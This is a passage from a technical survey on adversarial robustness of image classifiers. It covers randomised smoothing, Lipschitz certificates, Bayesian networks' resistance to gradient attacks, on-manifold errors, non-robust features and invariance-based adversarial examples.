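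### A random step and the worst step

A step of length ε changes f by at most ε‖g‖, when it points along the gradient. In a random direction, the change has a standard deviation of only ε‖g‖/√d, where d is the number of input values, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, so the typical change is about 55 times smaller than the worst one. (Under the max norm, the ratio for random signs is about 44 if the gradient entries look Gaussian.)

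Suppose an image's top class scores 2 points more than the runner-up, and the gradient of this margin has length 4. The smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary then has length 2/4 = 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by about 0.009, or 2.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is too little to see. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value is visible and has a typical length of 5.54, eleven times as long, but the margin's standard deviation under this noise is only 0.4. The margin is therefore five standard deviations from zero, and only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million changes class.

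*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that, for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, random noise that flips the label in 1% of cases must be at least 15 times as long as the shortest perturbation that flips it. The ratio can be below √2,500 = 50 because the noise only needs to flip the label that rarely.

For classifiers with curved boundaries, such as neural networks, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the factor √d still holds, up to constants, if the boundary is flat enough. They measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, and the curvature they can allow shrinks in proportion to 1/d. They also consider an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length is then √(d/m) times the worst-case distance,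 so an attacker with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the smallest one. On four image networks, the measured lengths exceeded this prediction by at most 10% on average. The smallest subspace tested had a hundredth of the dimensions, and the theorem's constants are loose for a single random direction.

The relation also works in reverse, from errors under noise to the distance of the nearest adversarial example. If a linear classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, its nearest error is at a distance of exactly

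−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away, while the noisy copies themselves are typically 5.54 away in 3,072 dimensions. They then found, for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the noise level that produced 1% errors on each image, and searched for the nearest error with PGD. Most images were close to the linear prediction. In their view, this means that adversarial examples need no strange decision boundary to explain them.

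But a network that follows this pattern can still be vulnerable to a chosen perturbation. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as a miniature poodle, which in a linear model would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, and an attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network departs from the pattern in another way, because it resists small perturbations better but is no more accurate under noise.

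Ford and colleagues make good use of noise to check claimed defences. Several published defences had only made the gradients useless to an attacker, and none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Testing them with noise would have revealed the problem without any attack.

### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing turns stability under noise into a guarantee by changing the model. This is the noise-based defence that Salman and colleagues attacked. It starts from any base classifier f and defines a smoothed classifier that returns the class f most often gives to x + η. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee for it; earlier proofs had given smaller radii. If the top class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation of Euclidean length below

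R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With two classes this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, a vote of 0.99 certifies a radius of 1.16 and a vote of 0.60 only 0.13. The variance of a yes-or-no vote is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Here, then, low variance under noise does imply robustness.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy inputs, one around x and one around x + δ. The only given fact about f is that it assigns the top class to a share p of the first cloud. Among all the regions that contain this share of the first cloud, one contains the least of the second. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best statistical test between two distributions, that region is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its share of the second cloud is

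Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For p = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 1, the top class's worst-case probability under noise is Φ(2.33 − 2) = 0.63, so it keeps its majority. It does so whenever ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). This formula doesn't include the input dimension because the noise distributions around the original and perturbed inputs differ only along δ. Knowing only p and σ can't guarantee a larger radius, since the top class loses its majority at R if the base classifier predicts it exactly on the worst-case half-space.

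The certified radius is still much smaller than the typical length of the random noise. On a 32 by 32 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, about 24 times the radius of 1.16 that a vote of 0.99 certifies. Against an attacker limited by the max norm, this radius guarantees protection only for changes of up to 1.16/√3072 = 0.021 per value, or about 5/255, which is less than the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

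### Abstention, and which model the certificate covers

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their prediction procedure counts the votes from noisy copies of the input and abstains unless the leading class is ahead by more than chance would explain. With 100 copies and a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, it answers if the votes split 70 to 30 but abstains if they split 60 to 40. Their certification procedure guesses the top class from 100 copies, then uses 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit for that class's share, and abstains if the limit is at or below one half.

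This is selective prediction with the spread of predictions under input noise as the uncertainty score. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the predictor abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can force an abstention with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can push the vote close to one half. Apart from the small failure rate, the perturbation can't make the predictor return a different class.

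Large radii require many samples, because even a unanimous sample leaves some doubt about the true share. With σ = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1%, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.75 and 100,000 certify about 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. In 3,072 dimensions, almost none of the noisy copies land near the original image, so the base network could misclassify the clean image and everything within a distance of 1 of it while the vote hardly changed. Ford and colleagues explain a further limit using the isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how Gaussian probability spreads in space. If the base network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, then at least half of those copies are within 1.16 of an input that it gets wrong. The same distance is the radius around the original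 image within which the smoothed classifier's prediction is guaranteed not to change.

The vote lowers accuracy because the base network must classify heavily corrupted images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of clean images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 0.5, it classified 57% of clean images correctly, and 37% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 1.

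### The margin bound

Another kind of certificate needs no noise. A function F that maps an input to a list of class scores has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

A perturbation δ then moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖, and the difference between two scores by at most √2 times that. The predicted class therefore cannot change within a radius of

margin / (√2 · L).

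Certifying a radius from the margin and the Lipschitz constant L takes one pass through the network. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but an attack reduces it to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24.

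The Lipschitz constant limits the steepest slope of a function, while the variance under noise reflects the average slope around one input. A single score with Lipschitz constant L has a variance of at most σ²L² under noise of any size σ, so a small constant implies stability under noise. Stability under noise does not imply a small constant, because a function can be steep in a place that the noise almost never reaches.

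L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but for ten layers with a constant of 2 each, that bound is 1,024. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) tightens the bound two- to threefold by leaving out units that stay inactive near the given input. The more common solution is to build the network from layers with a constant of 1 and train it for large margins.

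Randomised smoothing is an example of the same argument. Suppose p is the share of votes for a class when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. The noise flattens the function, so Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ with respect to the input, whatever the base network. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the input must move at least 1.16 before the vote is even.

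Both certificates concern stability, which Brau and colleagues stress is not the same as correctness. If a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

For Euclidean budgets, smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the two leading approaches, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Lipschitz networks had long been small, but in *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and replacing convolutions with shifts of the image features. On CIFAR-10, with additional synthetic training images, a 512-million-parameter version reached 92.7% clean accuracy. Its predictions were both correct and certified to a radius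 of at least 0.14 on 81.7% of images, and to at least 0.42 on 55.8%.

ImageNet remains much harder. The largest model certified 22.4% of images at radius 1, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, with 41.0% clean accuracy. In 2019, smoothing had already certified 37% at that radius, with 57% clean accuracy. But Lipschitz certificates are deterministic and require far less computation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applied both methods to one network that labels every pixel of an image, and smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to produce better certificates than the Lipschitz method.

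Recent work on smoothing tries to avoid training on noise, usually by using a pretrained diffusion model to remove noise from images before passing them to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier, and the denoiser can be part of it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser misestimates the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise that did the most damage after denoising and trained the classifier on the resulting images, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet above that of earlier smoothing methods.

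*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the sampling by passing the noise through a locally linearised network, and certifies nearly ten times faster. Cohen and colleagues' proof does not cover the errors introduced by approximating the real network this way.

The Lipschitz approach is hard to apply to transformers because standard attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They also warn that the programs that compute certificates can be wrong. Because of flaws in its code, one widely used implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the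 true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large.

### Noise variance as a measure of uncertainty

Variance under perturbation can also estimate how wrong a model is likely to be. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (Mi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to models that predict a number for every pixel, such as its distance from the camera. These models often lack a measure of uncertainty, and retraining them may be impossible. The method perturbs the input or an inner layer with flips and rotations, Gaussian noise or dropout, then takes the variance of the outputs at each pixel. For a model that sharpens images, for example, it produces eight rotated and mirrored versions of the input and reverses these changes in the outputs before comparing them.

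The justification starts from Chebyshev's inequality. If Z is the output under a random perturbation, then

P(|Z − E[Z]| ≥ t) ≤ Var(Z) / t².

This limits how often the output strays from its own average. To say something about the true value Y, let C = |E[Z] − Y| be the error of the average output. An output that is at least t away from Y must be at least t − C away from the average, so for t > C,

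P(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ Var(Z) / (t − C)².

But C is the error that the method is supposed to reveal, and nobody knows it at test time. Mi and colleagues drop it and use the variance alone, but a small variance is compatible with an error of any size. Suppose a point is 8 metres away and the perturbed outputs average 5 metres with a variance of 0.01. Then C is 3, and the theorem limits errors of 4 metres or more to 1% of perturbations. It does not limit errors of 3 metres, which is roughly the error of every output.

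The evidence for the method is empirical. In sharpening images and estimating depth, the variance tracked the actual errors about as well as Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, and sometimes better. When the perturbation was dropout, the method worked well at layers where dropout barely increased the error. The tests used ordinary images, on which a model may well be less stable where it is less accurate.

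An attacker can break that association. In the earlier example, with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, a perturbation of length 0.5 reaches the boundary, where half of the noisy copies fall on each side. If the linear approximation still holds at length 1, a perturbation of that length changes the margin to −2. Only one noisy copy in 3.5 million then returns to the correct class, so the wrong answer is just as stable under noise as the right one was.

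## Would a model with ideal uncertainty have adversarial examples?

The networks described so far had approximate posteriors, so their confident errors under attack might come from poor inference. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves that an idealised Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argues that Bayesian networks are protected in a different way, because the gradients that an attacker follows average to zero over the posterior. Both results draw on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. For MNIST, this is the set of images that look like handwritten digits, a tiny part of the space of all 784-pixel images.

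### The idealised Bayesian network

Gal and Smith consider two classes. Let p(x) be the averaged probability of class 1, and call a prediction confident if p(x) is above 1 − τ or below τ, where τ might be 0.1. Their definition of an adversarial example covers only confident predictions, so with this τ a wrong answer at 60% does not count. It includes a slightly changed input that switches the model from one confident answer to the other, and a meaningless image far from the training data that the model classifies confidently.

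The first condition is that the model must be invariant to every transformation that preserves the label. A transformation preserves the label if it leaves the class probabilities under the data distribution unchanged, as slightly shifting a digit presumably does. For the proof, the training set therefore also contains every transformed version of every training input. Each sampled network must fit this enlarged set perfectly, with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and no input may occur with both labels.

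The second condition is that epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, rises fast enough away from the training data. At a training point with label 1, p = 1. Since p is continuous, it stays above 1 − τ within some ball around the point, and the model confidently gives every input in that ball the point's own label. The same holds for label 0. Outside all these balls, the mutual information must exceed H(τ), the entropy of a prediction with probabilities τ and 1 − τ, which is 0.325 nats for τ = 0.1.

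Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so outside the balls the predictive entropy is also above H(τ), and p must lie between τ and 1 − τ. Every input is therefore either near a training point and given that point's label, or in a region where the model is not confident. Neither kind of input meets the definition of an adversarial example, which proves the theorem.

The second condition assumes the theorem's conclusion for inputs outside the balls, because it requires the model to be unconfident everywhere there. Taken literally, the condition can't hold. Because p is continuous, it is still at least 0.9 (or at most 0.1) at the edge of the region that the balls cover, so the predictive entropy, and therefore the mutual information, is at most 0.325 nats there. But the edge counts as outside, where the mutual information must be above 0.325 nats. A small repair is to keep the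 balls as they are and require only 0.199 nats outside them, which is the entropy of a prediction at 0.95. The theorem then rules out errors with a confidence of 0.95 or more.

The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the balls. If their radius is smaller than the perturbation budget, an attacker can move a correctly classified image out of its ball, where the model is no longer confident. The model's robust accuracy could then be zero without contradicting the theorem, which is about abstention. The proof also treats a training point's label as correct throughout its ball, which is true only if the real class does not change there.

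Without the invariance condition, a model could avoid adversarial examples by being uncertain about everything except its exact training images. Gal and Smith concede that it is very hard to say which transformations preserve the label for real data. They take the confidence of convolutional networks on most ordinary test images as evidence that they capture enough of the invariances. Carbone and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could check the condition.

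Gal and Smith stress that they do not prove that an idealised network exists. In some models, uncertainty rises too slowly away from the data, or not at all. They conjecture a relation between a Bayesian network's Lipschitz constant and its uncertainty. Part of such a relation is easy to derive. If p has Lipschitz constant L, it stays above 0.9 within a distance of 0.1/L from a training point with label 1, so a small constant guarantees a large ball around each such point. A small constant also delays the rise in uncertainty, because the mutual information can't pass 0.199 nats until p has fallen to 0.95, at a distance of at least 0.05/L. But no Lipschitz constant guarantees that uncertainty rises. If every sampled network outputs 1 everywhere, the constant and the mutual information are both zero.

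### Digits with a known density

To test these ideas, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability they could calculate. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, in this case two numbers, and decodes it again. They then defined a density over the codes for the digits 0, 1 and 4 and decoded 5,000 samples from it to make training images. When they attacked an ordinary network, the images fell in density as they became adversarial. In a Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, mutual information was high where density was low.

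They then attacked both kinds of network with a multi-step gradient method that had won a 2017 competition, and added random noise of the same size as a control:

| Budget and network | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy under attack | Entropy under noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.1, ordinary network | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
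| 0.2, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.2, ordinary network | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At the larger budget, the attack makes the ordinary network give a wrong answer almost every time, with near-total confidence. Against the sampled network, the attack does little more damage than noise, and the entropy rises. But noise changes the sampled network's answer in 23% of cases, compared with only 3% for the ordinary network. This resembles the fragility that Izmailov and colleagues found under image corruptions. At this budget, the entropy barely distinguishes an attack from noise.

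The attack computed each gradient from a single new sample of the weights. Its momentum term averages gradients over steps, but an attacker who averaged many samples at each step might have done better. The data also favour the off-manifold hypothesis, because every image comes from a code of two numbers. Almost any change to the pixels therefore leaves the manifold, so the attack had little opportunity to find errors on it.

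Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but did worse. On real MNIST digits, it left "holes", regions far from the training data where its mutual information was close to zero although Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a higher value. Gal and Smith searched the two-dimensional code space for these holes without using gradients. In a test with only about 15 images, 76% of the images they decoded from the holes were meaningless but received a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient attack. An ensemble of separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes. At a budget of 0.1, it cut the success rate of the competition attack on MNIST from 37% to 26%, but at 0.175 the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, down from 91%. On photographs of cats and dogs, the ensemble's mutual information detected adversarial images with an AUROC of 0.77, compared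 with 0.63 for a single dropout network.

### Gradients that cancel on average

Carbone and colleagues consider the limit of infinite training data and very large networks, where earlier theorems guarantee that training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the data manifold. Their argument doesn't require the model to detect an attack.

Their first lemma covers a point where the manifold fills a ball of the input space. The loss is zero throughout the ball, so its gradient is zero and gives a gradient attack no direction to move in. Such attacks can therefore succeed only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space. The loss is still constant along the manifold there, so any nonzero gradient must be perpendicular to it.

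The second lemma is that if a fully trained network has an off-manifold gradient v at some point, another network has the same outputs on the manifold but gradient −v at that point. Carbone and colleagues construct this other network by adding a function that is zero on the manifold but changes as the input moves off it. For example, if the second of two inputs is always zero in the data, then h(x₁) + 3x₂ and h(x₁) − 3x₂ fit the data equally well, with off-manifold slopes of 3 and −3.

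The prior then has to give the two networks equal weight. They agree on all the data, so they have the same likelihood, and under a flat prior they have the same posterior density. Averaging over the posterior should cancel v against −v.

This argument has two gaps. Carbone and colleagues state it for the gradient of the loss, but a smooth, nonnegative loss is at a minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there is zero for each network even without averaging. With squared loss, for example, the gradient is 2(f − y)∇ₓf, which vanishes at f = y even if the output has a slope of 3. The argument is therefore nontrivial only for the gradient of the output f. Also, the second lemma guarantees only that an opposite network exists. If three times as many weight settings have slope v as have slope −v, the average slope under a flat prior is v/2 rather than zero.

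Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, call the earlier cancellation a conjecture and prove a version of it for the output. They replace the flat prior with independent Gaussian priors on the weights and let the network become infinitely wide. The prior over functions then becomes a Gaussian process, which is defined by a covariance function K(x, x′) that gives the covariance of the outputs at any two inputs. After training on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its mean prediction is

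f̄(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the coefficients cᵢ depend on the training data but not on x. Suppose all the data lie in a linear subspace, and let v be a direction perpendicular to it. If K is a function g of the dot product x · xᵢ, its slope along v is

g′(x · xᵢ) · (v · xᵢ) = 0,

because v is perpendicular to every training input. The same holds if K depends on the distance between the inputs, and for the covariance functions of wide fully connected networks. This proof requires neither zero loss nor unlimited data.

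Only the mean of the off-manifold gradient cancels, as with the unlearned weight in the two-weight example. Bortolussi and colleagues note that its variance generally stays above zero. They tested a regression problem whose data lie on a line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average slope off the line was 0.013 for a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.123 for an ordinary one. With 16 units, the slopes were 0.056 and 0.434.

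On a curved manifold, the training inputs are not all perpendicular to the same off-manifold direction v. For data on a circle, the line from a test point to a training point 10 degrees away has a component along v equal to 9% of its length, compared with 50% for a training point 60 degrees away. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation when only nearby training points influence the prediction.

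Even perfect cancellation at a point does not limit the effect of a finite step. Suppose the average margin at a distance t off the manifold is 1 − 50t². Its slope is zero at t = 0, but at t = 0.2 the margin is −1 and the predicted class has changed. An attack that starts with a small random step can find this change, because the slope is already −1 at t = 0.01.

Whether a step off the subspace can change the predicted class depends on the covariance function. With K = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), a step of length t off the subspace multiplies every K(x, xᵢ) by exp(−t²/2ℓ²), and therefore multiplies the mean by the same factor. The mean shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, so an attacker has to move at least partly along the subspace to change the class. For other covariance functions, such as those of wide ReLU networks, the factor can differ between training points. The mean can then change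 sign, because it is a sum of positive and negative terms.

Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that a vanishing gradient does not guarantee robustness in a finite network. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so dividing the gradient by a million does not change the attack. They therefore compared gradient attacks with random signs at a budget of 0.1. Their MNIST network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 85% accurate under random signs, 96% under FGSM and 97% under PGD. They read this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. The gradient attacks also missed errors that random signs found, so the true robust accuracy was at most 85%. Feng and colleagues later re-evaluated such experiments and disputed the robustness.

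### Errors on the data manifold

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the off-manifold hypothesis on data whose manifold they knew exactly. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and its class is the sphere it lies on. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. Then they ran PGD from random points and moved each point back to its sphere after every step, so it stayed on the manifold and kept its true class.

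This attack did find errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that such distances follow from the geometry of the sphere. Among all sets that cover a given share μ of a sphere, a cap, the part cut off by a plane, lies farthest from the other points on average. In n dimensions, that average distance is roughly

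−Φ⁻¹(μ) / √n,

which is the earlier formula for a linear classifier under noise, with σ = 1/√n. For μ = 1% and n = 500, the distance is 0.10, and no model with that error rate can do much better. Doubling the distance requires an error rate of about 1.7 in a million. The trained networks came close to this limit whatever their architecture.

A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million samples, although most of its coefficients were outside this range. On a typical input, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can instead concentrate the input on one axis. If that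 axis has α = 1.1, the network misclassifies the point where the axis meets the inner sphere.

With 50 million training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary. The spheres result therefore does not contradict Carbone and colleagues' limit, in which the loss on the manifold is zero. However, the ReLU network was also trained on 50 million points and still made errors on the manifold.

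Gal and Smith answer that a rotation-invariant model needs only one training point from each sphere to classify both perfectly. They expect a Bayesian network without this invariance to avoid adversarial examples too, but to be uncertain about most new points. They expect nearest neighbours with a distance threshold to behave similarly. But in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), nearest neighbours fail on the outer sphere. Two random points there are typically 1.84 apart, while each is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner sphere. The threshold can prevent these errors only by rejecting nearly every new point on the outer sphere.

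Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested the Bayesian prediction directly. They used logistic regression on the squared inputs, which can represent the correct boundary, and trained it on 1,000 points. Their attack maximised the probability of the wrong class and could move anywhere on the sphere. They then evaluated the resulting inputs with a second, independent set of sampled models:

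| Method | Average probability of the true class | Highest wrong-class probability found | Same inputs, new models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Posterior sampling, prior favouring equal weights | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

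Accurate posterior sampling removed the confident errors, even though the adversarial inputs lay on the manifold, and the model stayed confident on ordinary inputs. The drop from 0.558 to 0.205 means the attack partly exploited the quirks of 1,000 particular samples. The true posterior's worst case is probably between these two values. A prior that favours equal weights, and so a nearly spherical boundary, did better still. This supports Gal and Smith's emphasis on invariance, but Bekasov and Murray chose the prior because they already knew the correct boundary.

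The Laplace approximation, a Gaussian fitted around the best weights, avoids confident errors only by being uncertain about everything. The bootstrap ensemble, which trains each model on a random resample of the data, hardly helps. Carbone and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of variation off the data manifold, but Bekasov and Murray's attack stayed on the manifold, which in their case is a sphere.

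Real images are less constrained by geometry. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies an average distance of 6.59 from the data. A convolutional network's errors covered 0.7% and were only 1.3 away, so something other than the error rate must explain why they are so close. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that real data may resemble a structured manifold more than a uniform sphere.

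### Features that predict the class but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input. They define a feature as a function f of the input, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays at or above zero when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for each input. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust.

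In their main experiment, they gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random target class, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network predicted that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, a picture of a dog labelled "cat" is mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was 63.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. When they chose the target by a fixed rule, so that each original class always received the same wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%, even though a network relying on the visible content of the images would have learned the wrong classes.

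This is hard to explain if the perturbations point straight off the manifold. If the data lay in a linear subspace and the perturbations were perpendicular to it, ordinary test images would contain none of the patterns that the new network had learned from the perturbations. The perturbations must therefore lie partly along directions in which natural images vary and that carry information about their class. The perturbed image may still be off the manifold, since a photograph with the shape of a dog and the fine texture of a cat may never occur naturally.

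A model with ideal uncertainty can be confidently wrong because of such a feature. Suppose two features have means of ±0.1 and ±1, depending on the class, and standard deviations of 0.05 and 1. The first predicts the class better, and an accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance:

score = 40x₁ + x₂.

At the centre of the positive class, the score is 5. Lowering the first feature by 0.2, too little for a person to notice, reduces the score to −3. The log-odds in this Gaussian model are twice the score, so the probability of the true class falls to 0.25%. This is the correct probability under the training distribution. The input is not unusual either, since it is only two standard deviations from the centre of the negative class. More data or better inference would make the model more certain of the wrong answer. Gal and Smith's invariance condition does not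 exclude the feature, because they define label-preserving transformations by the data distribution, and the change alters the label probabilities under that distribution.

Separately trained networks tend to learn the same useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. But they acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not rely on useful features.

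Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, try to separate the two kinds of adversarial example. They attack one network and measure how far the perturbation shifts the average prediction of four others, which differ only in their random starting weights. They then divide this shift by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 indicates that the attack changed features that all the networks use, while a value near 0 indicates that it exploited a "bug" in the attacked network.

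On CIFAR-10, many successful attacks with very small budgets exploited bugs, while most attacks with larger budgets changed shared features. The two kinds also reacted differently to small rotations, crops and colour changes. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's target label 95% of the time, but examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct class 86% of the time. Predictive variance across networks could therefore reveal attacks that exploit bugs but would tend to miss those that change shared features. A bug in one network is also less useful to an attacker who targets the networks' average prediction.

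The account of non-robust features is still incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set containing only the features of an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on it produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training itself. They found that the supposedly robust training set still contained non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how separate the two types of feature are, arguing that some non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with robust ones.

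### Changes that should alter the answer

A model can also be too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered within the budget so that their true class, as judged by people, changes but the model's prediction doesn't. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but a robust model still classifies it as a 3.

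They created such images for MNIST with a max-norm budget of 0.4 and asked 40 people to label them. An automated method changed the label people gave in 37% of cases, and editing by hand changed it in 88%. They then tested a network certified to keep at least 87% accuracy under any perturbation of this size. Its labels matched people's labels on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label on images for which that label was no longer right.

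The same problem affects the balls in Gal and Smith's proof. If a ball around a 3 contains an image that people read as a 5, the idealised network classifies that image as a 3 with high confidence and low mutual information. The image is not an adversarial example by their definition, because the predicted class did not change.

Smaller balls would avoid the error, but some harmless changes would then fall outside them. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a change with a Euclidean length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A model that remains confident it sees a goldfinch after any change of this length will misclassify the pineapple, while a model that becomes uncertain after every such change will also reject the goldfinch picture with imperceptible noise.

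On MNIST, models can be too stable and still score well because the dataset contains features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict the digit 8 in MNIST's tidy images and remains predictive under a perturbation budget of 0.4, but it presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8 in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust models agree with people more often, though models trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

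The invariance condition is meant to solve this problem by extending the region of confidence only along harmless changes. Doing this for human labels would require a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a nearest-neighbour rule that used it would be one.

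## Do uncertainty scores flag adversarial inputs when the attacker ignores them?

Uncertainty scores often separate adversarial inputs from clean ones when the attacker only tries to change the predicted class. Which score works depends on the data and on how far the attack pushes the input past the decision boundary. In nearly all of the experiments that support detection, the attacker optimises against the classifier alone, so any change in the score is a side effect.

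### Dropout variance and feature density

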